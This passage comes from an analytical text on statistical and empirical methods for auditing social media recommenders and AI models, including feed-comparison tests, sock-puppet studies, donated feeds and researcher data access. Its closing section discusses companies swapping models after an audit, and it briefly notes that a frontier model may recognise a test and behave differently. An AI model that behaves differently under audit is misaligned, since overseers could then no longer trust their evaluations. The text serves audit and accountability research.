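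Some of the reports were still missing on 1 December 2026, so it is too early to compare the third round's opinions with those of the first two. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now measure their child protection against the guidelines. This improves on benchmarks that each platform wrote for itself, because readers can compare the results.

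It may also make it easier for an auditor to disagree with a client. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and risk adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, the firm that X had replaced, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. FTI didn't need to sample feeds to reach this finding, because Pornhub openly declined to take the measure in dispute.

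The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the auditor then has a year to finish the report, so the first audits of these three services should be complete by about December 2027.

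## Testing a content rule by comparing feeds

YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing a setting, but it published no measure of how much two feeds must differ for the difference to be meaningful. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes one. Its audit works for any rule that requires the filter to behave similarly under inputs x and x′, for every pair on a list the auditor draws up.

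An input is everything the platform uses to build a feed, including the user's history, their contacts and the posts available that day. In one of the paper's examples, the rule is that left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar articles with medical advice on COVID-19. Each pair then consists of two users, real or invented, who differ only in their politics. Cen and Shah call such rules counterfactual, because they compare what a person sees with what they would have seen if one fact about them had been different. Many content rules don't have this form, and a platform that showed the same hate speech to everybody would pass a test that only compares feeds.

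### How the test works

For each pair, the auditor does the following:

1. Run the platform's filter on x and on x′, which gives two feeds of m items each. This takes only black-box access, the ability to give a system inputs and see its outputs.
2. Treat each feed as m random draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, θ for the first feed and θ′ for the second.
3. Estimate the parameters from the feeds. The estimates are θ̃ and θ̃′.
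4. Fail the platform if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) · χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the squared difference between the estimates, weighted by I(θ̃), the Fisher information, which measures how much one item reveals about each parameter. A given gap counts for more when the items in a feed vary little. (If there are several parameters, I(θ̃) is a matrix, and the ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number.)

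On the right, r is the number of parameters and ε is the accepted risk that a compliant platform fails the test. The term χ²ᵣ(1 − ε), found in standard tables, is the value that the sum of the squares of r independent standard normal variables stays below with probability 1 − ε. The factor 2/m allows for sampling error in both estimates, which shrinks as the feeds get longer.

Suppose the auditor scores each article by how strongly it favours vaccination and compares only the average scores, so r = 1. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) is known. At ε = 5% the value in the table is 3.84, so the auditor fails the platform if the averages differ by at least √(2 × 3.84/m) standard deviations, which is 0.39 with 50 items and 0.12 with 500.

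A true gap of 0.3 standard deviations means that a random article from the higher-scoring feed outscores one from the other feed about 58% of the time. With 50 items per feed, the measured gap will be 0.3, give or take 0.2. The platform passes if the measured gap is below 0.39, which happens about two times in three. With 500 items per feed, it passes only 0.3% of the time.

### The guarantee about users' decisions

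Cen and Shah want to limit how much feeds influence what people do. They imagine two identical users who each see one of the feeds and then face the same choices, such as whether to get vaccinated. The filter is "decision-robust" if nobody could tell with high confidence from the users' decisions that their feeds came from different distributions.

The auditor can test this without observing any decisions. In the paper's model, a filter can influence decisions only through the feed, so an auditor who can't find a difference in the feeds can't find one in the decisions either. The paper also shows that, under further conditions, its estimation method corresponds to the "most gullible user", whose decisions depend on the feed more than anyone else's.

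The theorem behind the test guarantees that, as m grows without limit, the risk of failing a compliant platform is at most ε. With one parameter, the test also becomes the best of its type at detecting a difference, but with several it only approximates the best test. The theorem gives no minimum feed length for these results, and a user may scroll through only a few dozen items at a time.

Even with long feeds, the guarantee covers only one pair of readers. A difference between feeds that is undetectable in one person's decisions could still change the vaccination rate if it is present in the feeds of ten million people.

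### Who has to prove what

The 5% here is the risk of failing a platform that complies, whereas in the invoice audit it was the risk of passing a company whose deviation rate was at the tolerable limit. As in the fairness audits by betting, compliance is the starting hypothesis, so a platform may pass only because there was too little data. If the platform supplied feeds of three items, it would pass 93% of the time with the same gap of 0.3.

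Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this choice of starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. The company has an incentive to hand over more data only if the auditor presumes non-compliance. As an example, they criticise New York City's law on automated hiring tools for requiring "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying the starting hypothesis. A statistically significant result can only be evidence against the starting hypothesis. If the auditor presumes that a tool is unbiased, an employer whose tool really is unbiased could therefore collect data for years without a significant result.

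Cen and Shah defend the presumption of compliance by arguing that auditors shouldn't chase false leads or start a costly investigation without good evidence. This argument is convincing when the next step is a fine or a lawsuit, but much less so when it is a public statement that the platform complies. An auditor under the DSA needs reasonable assurance for a positive conclusion, and a pass based on two 50-item feeds doesn't provide it.

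### Making the platform prove similarity

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would be unacceptable, and presumes that the true gap is at least that large. The platform passes only if the data rule this out. With one parameter and a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance, the measured gap plus 1.645 times its standard error (its typical sampling error) must be below the margin.

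With 50 items per feed, the standard error is 0.2, so the allowance for error is 0.33. If the margin is 0.3, no pair of feeds can pass, even if their averages are identical. At that margin, a platform with no true gap needs 241 items per feed for a 90% chance of passing, and one with a true gap of 0.1 needs 429. Tightening the margin to 0.1 raises the requirement for a platform with no gap to 2,165 items per feed, because a margin one-third as wide needs nine times as many items.

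The table shows the chance that a platform passes on a single pair.

| True gap, in standard deviations | Cen and Shah's test, 50 items | Cen and Shah's test, 500 items | Equivalence test, 241 items, margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 0.3% | 5% |

The 500-item column shows another weakness of the original test. Its starting hypothesis is that the two distributions are exactly the same, so with enough data it will fail a platform for a trivial difference. With 5,000 items, a gap of 0.1 would almost always lead to failure. The verdict therefore depends on the length of the feeds as well as on how the platform treats its users. An equivalence test requires the auditor to state how large a gap is acceptable, which the original test does not.

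An auditor with only 50 items can at least report the range of gaps that fit the data. If the averages differ by 0.1, the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.49, so the audit has ruled out neither equal treatment nor a gap of 0.3.

### A thousand pairs

In Cen and Shah's basic procedure, a platform fails if even one pair fails. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 independent pairs with ε at 1%. On average, ten pairs from a fully compliant platform fail by chance, and the probability that none fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Small risks add up in the same way across the 75 obligations in X's audit.

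The auditor can lower ε, or let a set share of the pairs fail, which Cen and Shah suggest as an option. That share has to be larger than ε. If the auditor allows 1% of the pairs to fail, a compliant platform still fails the audit about 42% of the time. If the auditor allows 2%, a compliant platform fails less than 0.2% of the time.

Cen and Shah test individual pairs because a good average can hide bad outcomes for a minority, but the allowance can hide them too. Suppose ten of the 1,000 pairs concern a small religious group, and the platform treats that group so differently that all ten fail. With an allowance of 2%, the platform would still pass about 60% of the time. Setting a separate allowance for each group would help.

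Lowering ε instead makes each test weaker. To keep the overall risk of wrongly failing the platform at 5%, the auditor could divide 5% by 1,000 and use 0.005% for each pair. In the vaccination example with 50 items, the gap needed to fail a pair then rises from 0.39 to 0.81 standard deviations. The auditor would still catch a platform with a gap of 0.3 on every pair, since at least one of the 1,000 pairs would almost certainly fail. If only one pair had that gap, the auditor would catch it about 0.5% of the time.

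In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on X. They gave groups of simulated accounts the same personality but a different apparent age, gender or location, and measured six properties of the posts that X recommended. When they pooled all 14 personalities, 2 of the 18 effects were significant at the 5% level. Accounts that appeared older got more toxic posts, and accounts that appeared to be in more urban locations got fewer polarising ones. Neither effect remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

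The results for individual personalities are harder to dismiss. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The effects aren't independent, since the six properties overlap and the three comparisons for each personality share one baseline group. But joint tests, which check all the effects on a property together, gave evidence of some response for all six. Morosini and colleagues therefore conclude that X's algorithm reacts to these signals in different directions for different users, and they treat the individual effects as exploratory. That seems right, though a regulator couldn't use this conclusion to decide which group to protect.

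### A baseline that the user chose

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) use almost the same test to compare a user's feed with a baseline the user has agreed to, such as posts from followed accounts in chronological order. They designed this comparison for the United States, where free-speech law makes it hard for the government to define acceptable content. The platform gives the auditor black-box access to the filter and to a program that produces the baseline.

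This version limits the risk of wrongly failing a compliant platform to at most 1/n for each of n inputs. ATest run at that limit gives the platform little protection. With 1,000 independent inputs and a 0.1% risk on each, a compliant platform would fail 63% of the time. An auditor who wants a low overall risk has to set a much smaller risk per input.

In the paper's simulation, each feed contained 30 items, each with one score, and the risk was 1%. Feeds failed more often as their average moved away from the baseline, but a more varied feed could move further before failing. Cen and colleagues see this as a benefit because it gives a platform that wants to pass a reason to mix viewpoints instead of building echo chambers.

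It could also be a loophole. In the vaccination example, with the true gap fixed at 0.5 and 50 items, the platform's chance of failing falls from 71% to 38% if it adds enough variety to both feeds to raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. Adding strongly pro-vaccine and strongly anti-vaccine articles would have this effect without improving the medical advice.

The paper acknowledges a problem with the baseline. If someone follows mostly conspiracy theorists, a feed full of conspiracy theories will match their baseline.

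### Auditing over time

In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2024; the framework dates from 2022), Huleihel and Refael object that both of these audits treat a feed as a set of independent draws at one moment. A platform could comply during the test and break the rule afterwards. In their model, the chance of each item depends on the item before it. The auditor watches a user's filtered and reference feeds over a period and compares what tends to follow each type of content in the two feeds.

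The auditor then averages the differences over all users and compares the average with two limits, ε₁ and ε₂. The platform should pass if the average is at most ε₁ and fail if it is at least ε₂. The procedure gives the right answer in either case with a chosen probability, but has no such guarantee for averages between the limits. This largely solves the burden-of-proof problem, because a pass is evidence that the average difference is below ε₂.

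Comparing feeds requires a lot of data because the auditor must see every type of content many times. If the rarest type makes up one item in 10,000 and the auditor needs to see it 50 times, the test requires about 500,000 items. That is almost seven years of feeds for someone who views 200 items a day. The auditor also has to fix the observation period in advance, unlike in the betting tests described earlier.

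Huleihel and Refael prefer an average to the "most gullible user" because that user may be unrealistically gullible and cause too many false alarms. But an auditor worried about a minority should use the worst-case version, which the paper also describes.

### What the auditor has to assume

Cen and Shah's test requires the auditor to choose a family of distributions for the feeds, and it can miss differences outside that family. For example, if one user gets only neutral articles on vaccines and the other gets half strongly in favour and half strongly against, the average scores are equal. A test of averages would then almost always pass the platform, however long the feeds were.

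A richer family reduces this danger but weakens the test. With 50 items and ten unrelated scores per article instead of one, a gap in a single score would have to reach about 0.86 standard deviations for the test to detect it, if the other nine matched exactly. Cen and Shah also warn that somebody could design the scores to make the rule ineffective, so the auditor should not rely on scores that only the platform can check.

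The least realistic assumption is that the articles in a feed are independent. Recommenders often show several similar items in a row. If articles come in runs of five with the same score, a feed of 50 contains only as much information as 10 independent articles. A test that treats all 50 as independent would fail a compliant platform 38% of the time instead of 5%.

The auditor also chooses the pairs, so unless the choice is random, the result applies only to those pairs. The auditor should keep the list of pairs secret, because a platform that has seen it can run the test in advance and adjust those feeds.

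Choosing what should differ within a pair is also hard. To test a rule against targeting advertisements by sexual orientation, the auditor could change only the user's stated orientation. But this would miss targeting based on what the platform may infer about orientation from the accounts a user follows. Cen and Shah suggest changing such proxies as well, but then the two users would also differ in their interests, and the platform could fairly say it was responding to those.

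Finally, the auditor must be able to run the filter on any input they choose. A platform could provide this access, but Morosini and colleagues didn't have it for X. They couldn't submit the same viewing history with a different birth date, so they ran separate accounts for 24 days and recorded what X showed each one.

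## Measuring a recommender from outside the company

Most outside researchers, like Morosini and colleagues on X, lack black-box access. They can instead create accounts, ask real users to share their feeds, or change the feeds of users who consent. Each method samples feeds from a different population, and the choice of population can determine the result.

### Accounts without a person behind them

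A simulated account, or sock puppet, is a profile that a program operates according to a script. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used such accounts to test whether TikTok treated the two American parties alike. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts and ran each one for seven days:

1. Each account got its own phone, reset to factory settings, with a false GPS position and an internet address in New York, Texas or Georgia.
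2. It got a common American name and an age between 22 and 24.
3. For one day, it watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. A neutral group in Georgia skipped this step.
4. For six days, it watched what TikTok recommended, and the researchers recorded the videos.

Three language models then judged the political leaning of each video that had an English transcript, about a quarter of the total. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favouring the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

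Because the accounts shared an age range, a type of phone and a viewing routine, those factors can't explain the gap. The researchers matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but the channels still differed in who ran them. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may treat people who watch politicians differently from people who watch influencers, whatever the party. The measured popularity of the videos didn't account for the gap either, and the study can't establish what did. The method doesn't always find that a platform favours Republicans. According to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew.

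The study's population is week-old accounts that follow this script. Few real people spend their first day on TikTok watching 400 videos in support of one party, or take an hour's break after every ten videos, as these accounts did to avoid detection. Only 323 of the 567 runs entered the analysis. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that TikTok shut down some accounts and internet outages stopped others. They paired each remaining account with one from the same state and week that supported the other party, cut the longer run to the length of the shorter, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results apply only to accounts that TikTok didn't shut down before they had watched enough videos.

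### A different script, a different answer

Solarova and colleagues warn that account settings and session length can change an audit's conclusions. The clearest evidence comes from *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), in which Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier audits of the platform. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer had the strongest effect.

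The length of the test also affected the results. When accounts spent longer on videos about chosen topics, such as pets or cooking, the share of those videos in their feeds rose steadily. When accounts "liked" such videos instead, the share fell until the accounts had seen about 1,000 videos, then rose above the share for accounts that watched longer. An auditor who stopped after 800 videos could have concluded that liking a topic makes TikTok show less of it. At 250 videos a day, the reversal would take about four days to appear.

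The apparent effect of location also depended on the measure, and was much smaller with a looser one. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in pairs of feeds. By a strict measure, feeds in the United States were 25–38% similar to one another and about a tenth as similar to most of the foreign feeds. By a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share a single hashtag or part of one, the US feeds were 80–90% similar to one another and about 65% similar to most of the foreign feeds.

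Some audits may not have tested the action they meant to test. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The records of ordinary accounts that used TikTok only through its website had the same gap. The recommender may never have received those signals, which would also undermine comparisons between liking and watching. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) avoids this risk by auditing the phone app, whereas most earlier audits used the website.

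Disguising an account's location is risky too. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the study and 15 afterwards, possibly because some of the servers were not in their stated countries. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the audit was impossible. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan from computers physically in the country, and used each simulated account only once so that its history couldn't affect another test.

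Even two accounts with identical settings and behaviour get different feeds. In Mosnar and colleagues' test, the average similarity between two such feeds was only 10%, compared with 35% in one of the earlier audits. Auditors have to distinguish any effect of age or location from this background variation.

Results on politics also vary between audits. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used language models to operate 68 accounts. On US politics, TikTok gradually showed these accounts more videos that opposed their stance, whereas earlier audits had found a push to the right. Political events or the accounts' behaviour may explain the difference. On Twitter (now X), *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* found that the first accounts a bot followed strongly affected the content it later received. Bots that started with right-leaning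 sources stayed on the right, while those that started on the left drifted towards the centre.

Simulated accounts are the best outside method for testing whether a single setting changes a feed. Meßmer and Degeling point out that these accounts don't require the platform's cooperation, although most platforms forbid them. But a researcher can't estimate what an average teenager sees by running more copies of one script, because the extra copies only make the estimate for that script more precise.

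### Borrowing feeds from real users

A browser extension can record the feed of a real person whose account has years of history. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's algorithmically ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets, with the two sets mixed together in random order.

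Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Participants also felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They wanted the ranked feed's political tweets slightly less than the chronological feed's, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

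The comparison is strong because each participant supplied both feeds. If angry people were more likely to volunteer, their anger would affect both. But self-selection limits who the result applies to. Participants had to use Chrome, follow at least 50 accounts and agree to install the extension. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%).

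Researchers can correct for differences like these by weighting. Suppose the effect of ranking on some outcome is 0.30 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.10 for everyone else. A sample that is 56% Democratic gives an average of 0.21, and weighting Democrats down to 43% gives 0.19. But this only works for traits that researchers have measured in both the sample and the population. They can't weight for willingness to let a stranger's software read one's feed, because no survey has measured how common it is among Twitter users.

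The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm influences both feeds. Comparing the two could therefore understate its total effect.

Dividing a volunteer sample into groups also leaves few people in each. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* had 51 far-left participants. Twitter amplified tweets from the far-left accounts these participants followed, by an estimated 21.8%, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 42.6%. For right-leaning accounts, the estimate was −11.2%, with an interval of −32.8% to 12.4%, so the algorithm could have shown their tweets less or more.

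A sample with millions of posts can still represent few people. *The Community Archive* (2026), a collection of donated X archives, contains 5.4 million posts from 244 accounts, and a fifth of the accounts wrote 64% of the posts. An average over all posts would mostly reflect about 50 people. These archives contain what people wrote rather than what they saw, but donated feeds have the same problem if some donors scroll much more than others.

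Users can also request their viewing history under the GDPR and give it to researchers. The history covers months of ordinary use, including use on phones, which a browser extension would miss. But researchers have to look up the videos, and some are no longer available. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes a project with about 260,000 donated videos. One in eight was still public but unavailable through TikTok's interface for researchers. Many of these were marked as advertisements, so the gaps would especially affect a study of advertising.

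### Changing the feed

Recording feeds shows what the recommender selects, but measuring how a different ranking would affect people requires changing the ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, a language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension rearranged the feed before the participant saw it.

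The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people completing it. It lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three. One trial moved hostile posts far down the feed, and a separate trial added more of them. Each had its own randomly chosen control group. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Effect on warmth | 95% interval |
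|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The researchers equate the two-point change with about three years of cooling in Americans' feelings towards the other party. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused them. Most participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers the researchers wanted.

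Even when random assignment makes the groups comparable, the participants may not be typical users. Piccardi and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans from survey panels, told them to use X in a browser, and excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. On average, 32% of the posts participants saw were political. The result therefore applies to partisans who see a fair amount of politics on X. The feed of someone who mostly reads about football would contain few hostile posts to remove.

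Outsiders can also rearrange only the posts the platform sends. For the trial that added hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. A platform can draw on its whole stock of posts and randomise users who never volunteered for a study, which gives it a much better sample. Twitter's 2022 amplification study, the best-known example of research with that access, found that the algorithm amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones, according to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*. The disadvantage of company-run experiments is that the company decides which ones outsiders learn about.

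In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, switching people to a chronological feed, or showing them less from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarisation. Both this and the apparently conflicting result from X could be right, because they concern different changes to the feed. A chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of them. Neither kind of experiment shows what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, because people might then start to write different posts.

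### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme channels, largely because they sampled different things. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an influential 2020 study that followed recommendations from video to video and traced paths from pseudo-intellectual channels to the far right. Other studies looked at how real users reached extreme channels. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of these studies, users often came through links on other sites or because they already subscribed.

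A path through the recommendations shows where a viewer could end up by accepting what YouTube suggests, but not whether many people take that path. Browsing records show what people did, including when they ignored a suggestion or came looking for something.

The viewing history behind the recommendations matters too. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 viewers have watched many extreme videos, and that 20% of the recommendations they get are extreme. For the other 990 viewers, the figure is 0.1%. If each viewer gets 100 recommendations, the results are:

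| Whose recommendations the researcher samples | Extreme recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers with an extreme history | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Viewers with another history | 99 of 99,000 | 0.1% |
| All viewers | 299 of 100,000 | 0.3% |

Two researchers studying the same YouTube recommender could get very different results. One who trains simulated accounts on extreme videos would report that 20% of recommendations are extreme, while one who samples viewers at random would report 0.3%. The lower figure is correct for the average viewer, but it would mislead someone worried about radicalisation, because two-thirds of the extreme recommendations go to 1% of viewers.

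Even the 20% doesn't show that YouTube caused anyone's interest in extreme videos, since those viewers may have sought them out. Researchers can better test the recommender's contribution by giving a simulated account a real person's viewing history and then having it follow only recommendations. The recommender is probably pushing viewers towards extreme videos if the account moves towards them faster than the person did, while the person's own choices probably matter more if it moves more slowly.

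### Posts that vanish before anyone samples them

Any study that looks up posts some time after they were published misses those that have disappeared. *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of political TikTok videos that was later extended, found that 39.7% of videos about the German federal election had disappeared after 16 months. That averages about 2.5 percentage points a month, but the loss probably isn't steady. Of the videos about a state election in Saxony, 18.7% had disappeared within four and a half months, or about 4 points a month.

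This loss also biases the sample, because some kinds of post disappear more often than others. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded what TikTok recommended to a simulated account around Germany's 2025 election, then checked which posts were still online. By early March, 79% of the non-political posts remained, but only 54% of the political ones. At those rates, a feed that was originally 10% political would have looked only 7% political to a researcher collecting it then. Many of the lost posts had been widely watched. In most of the checks, a third or more had already passed 100,000 plays.

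In the federal election data, creators made about two-thirds of the deletions themselves. TikTok apparently removed the rest, about 13% of all the videos in that data, although the researchers had to infer this from its error codes. TikTok says it removes fewer than 1% of all published videos in a quarter for breaking its rules. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), which used a much broader sample, found that about 23% of videos had been deleted and another 23% were private, though some of the private ones may never have been public.

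Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples that auditors take before moderation from those they take afterwards. The later sample shows what moderation missed, but not how much harmful material people uploaded. It can also understate what users saw, because a video may reach a large audience before the platform removes it. To measure exposure, an auditor therefore has to record feeds as users see them or get the platform's logs.

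Researchers can't always keep the data they collect through official channels. Bekavac and Mayer report that TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available. Meta sends researchers lists of posts to delete. These rules help protect people who have withdrawn a post, but they prevent anyone else from checking the original analysis.

### What the law now lets researchers see

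Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Platforms mostly provide public data through research interfaces. Bekavac and Mayer tested two of these interfaces by searching for posts shown to their simulated accounts. They retrieved about 75% of the posts from TikTok's feed and 50% from Instagram's. Each percentage comes from a single account simulating an interest in politics, so it may not hold for other feeds.

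On Instagram, the main obstacle was a minimum number of followers, which Meta has since lowered twice. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how much of their account's feed each limit would exclude:

| Minimum followers | When it applied | Share of posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 2% |

This is a real improvement, but Meta allows only 1,000 queries a week, and the simulated accounts saw 200 to 300 posts a day. If every post needed its own query, a week's quota wouldn't cover one person's feed for that week. Both companies also leave out labels that appear to show whether they restricted a post's reach, which an auditor would particularly want to know.

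The European Commission fined X partly for giving researchers too little access to data, and has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta broke the same rule. Researchers still report long delays and unexplained refusals. Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box* points out that many researchers outside the EU have no comparable right to data.

Researchers need non-public data to sample feeds, because even a perfect interface for public posts wouldn't show who saw which post. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request such data, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, according to KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door*. In principle, a researcher could now ask for a random sample of the feeds a platform showed to real users, with identities removed. This would avoid the artificial behaviour of simulated accounts and the self-selection of volunteers.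 None of the feed studies described here used such data, so the main practical gain so far is better access to public posts.

Researchers would still need a way to check the data a platform gives them. Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps in the official data only because they had collected posts independently, which platforms' terms often restrict. They want the DSA to explicitly allow independent collection, which seems sensible.

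## Systems that change or recognise the audit

Even complete and accurate data describe a system only as it behaved during collection. Users may get something different a month later, or the company may treat auditors differently from customers. A frontier model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Any of these can make the conclusion wrong, even if the sample was perfectly random.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

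Facebook changed its algorithm during the 2020 election experiment described earlier. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users randomly assigned a chronological feed with users who kept the ranked one, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. Because the algorithm changed during the experiment, this result does not by itself show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

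During those three months, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated the effect in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), using separate data on how often users viewed links to news sites. In the period when the changes probably applied, starting on 3 November, untrustworthy sites' share of those views was about 24% lower.

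Suppose the changes cut untrustworthy content by 24% on the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41%. If the cut had applied throughout the experiment, the figure without the changes would be about 22%. These are rough estimates, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the effect.

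Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This was a reasonable caveat about other algorithms, but readers couldn't learn from it that Meta altered this one during the study. Because the researchers assigned users at random, their comparison is still valid for what Facebook showed people that autumn, but it doesn't cover Facebook's usual algorithm.

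Meta had an obvious reason, unrelated to the study, for making the changes, and Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse it of trying to influence the result. But they point out that a company could conceivably improve its image through such changes if it knew researchers were studying it.

### What spreading the sample over time can repair

EU audit rules ask for samples that take account of changes to the service. Suppose 2% of a platform's feeds break a rule for ten months of the year and 8% do in the other two. The average for the year is 3%, but an auditor who samples only in one of the ten better months will measure about 2%, however large the sample. Drawing feeds at random from the whole year will give about 3%.

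Auditors can infer little about any one version of the system from the average, though, because 59 feeds spread over the year leave only about five for each month. They can also easily miss a short change altogether, since there is a 32% chance that none of the 59 feeds, if taken at random moments, comes from a given week.

Spreading the sample also can't separate the effect of a change in the algorithm from the effects of the events that prompted it. In November 2020 the election changed what people posted and read while Meta was changing the ranking, so a comparison of October with November mixes the two effects. A platform can separate them by keeping a random group of users on the old version and comparing both versions in the same week. Outsiders can't do this, and they often don't know that anything has changed. Bagchi and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues preregistered their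 experiment, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The timing of most of the 63 changes is still not public.

A sample of past versions also can't cover future ones. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates that Facebook's ranking of news changed again after the experiment, so even a perfect measurement from 2020 would describe a feed that people no longer get.

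### When the company can swap the model

A company that wanted to mislead an auditor could behave well during the audit and change the system afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyse this as a game:

1. The company tells the auditor what kind of model it uses.
2. The auditor puts a set of inputs to the model and records the answers.
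3. The company may then install any other model of the same kind, as long as it gives the same answers to those inputs. Otherwise the auditor could expose the swap by asking again.

The auditor wants an estimate that is accurate for the tested model and stays accurate after any permitted swap. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the kind of model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing inputs does better than choosing them at random. This is because the auditor cannot use the model's answer to one input to rule out any answer to another.

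If a company can change its model while keeping the same answers for the people audited, random sampling may work as well as any other method, but it still works poorly. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for loans. The auditor tests the model on 500 of each, and it approves 40% of both groups. The company then installs a model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 people, approves all the remaining men and rejects all the remaining women. The approval rates are now 94% for men and 4% for women, but repeating the audit on the same people would not detect the change. To rule out a gap above 5 percentage points after any such change, the auditor would have to test 95% of the applicants.

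No bank would want that replacement model, because it ignores whether people can repay. Godinot and colleagues therefore also tested common models for tabular data, and found that the more flexible ones gave the company more room to manipulate the result. The study covered only models that give yes-or-no answers. Frontier models are far more flexible than these, so they are unlikely to be easier to audit.

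Godinot and colleagues hope to persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. In their game, though, the auditor only repeats old inputs. Even with black-box access, an auditor could return unannounced with a new random sample, sent through ordinary customer accounts, and test whatever model customers are getting. This works only if the company can't tell the auditor's accounts from those of real customers.

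The same comparison can catch honest mistakes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists examples in which companies shared data with researchers that contained errors or did not match what users saw.

### Checking that customers get the audited model

Instead of repeating the whole audit, an auditor can check whether the company is still serving the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, which means asking whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. A simple version works like this:

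1. During the audit, give the model a set of prompts many times each and keep the answers.
2. Later, give the same prompts to the service that customers use.
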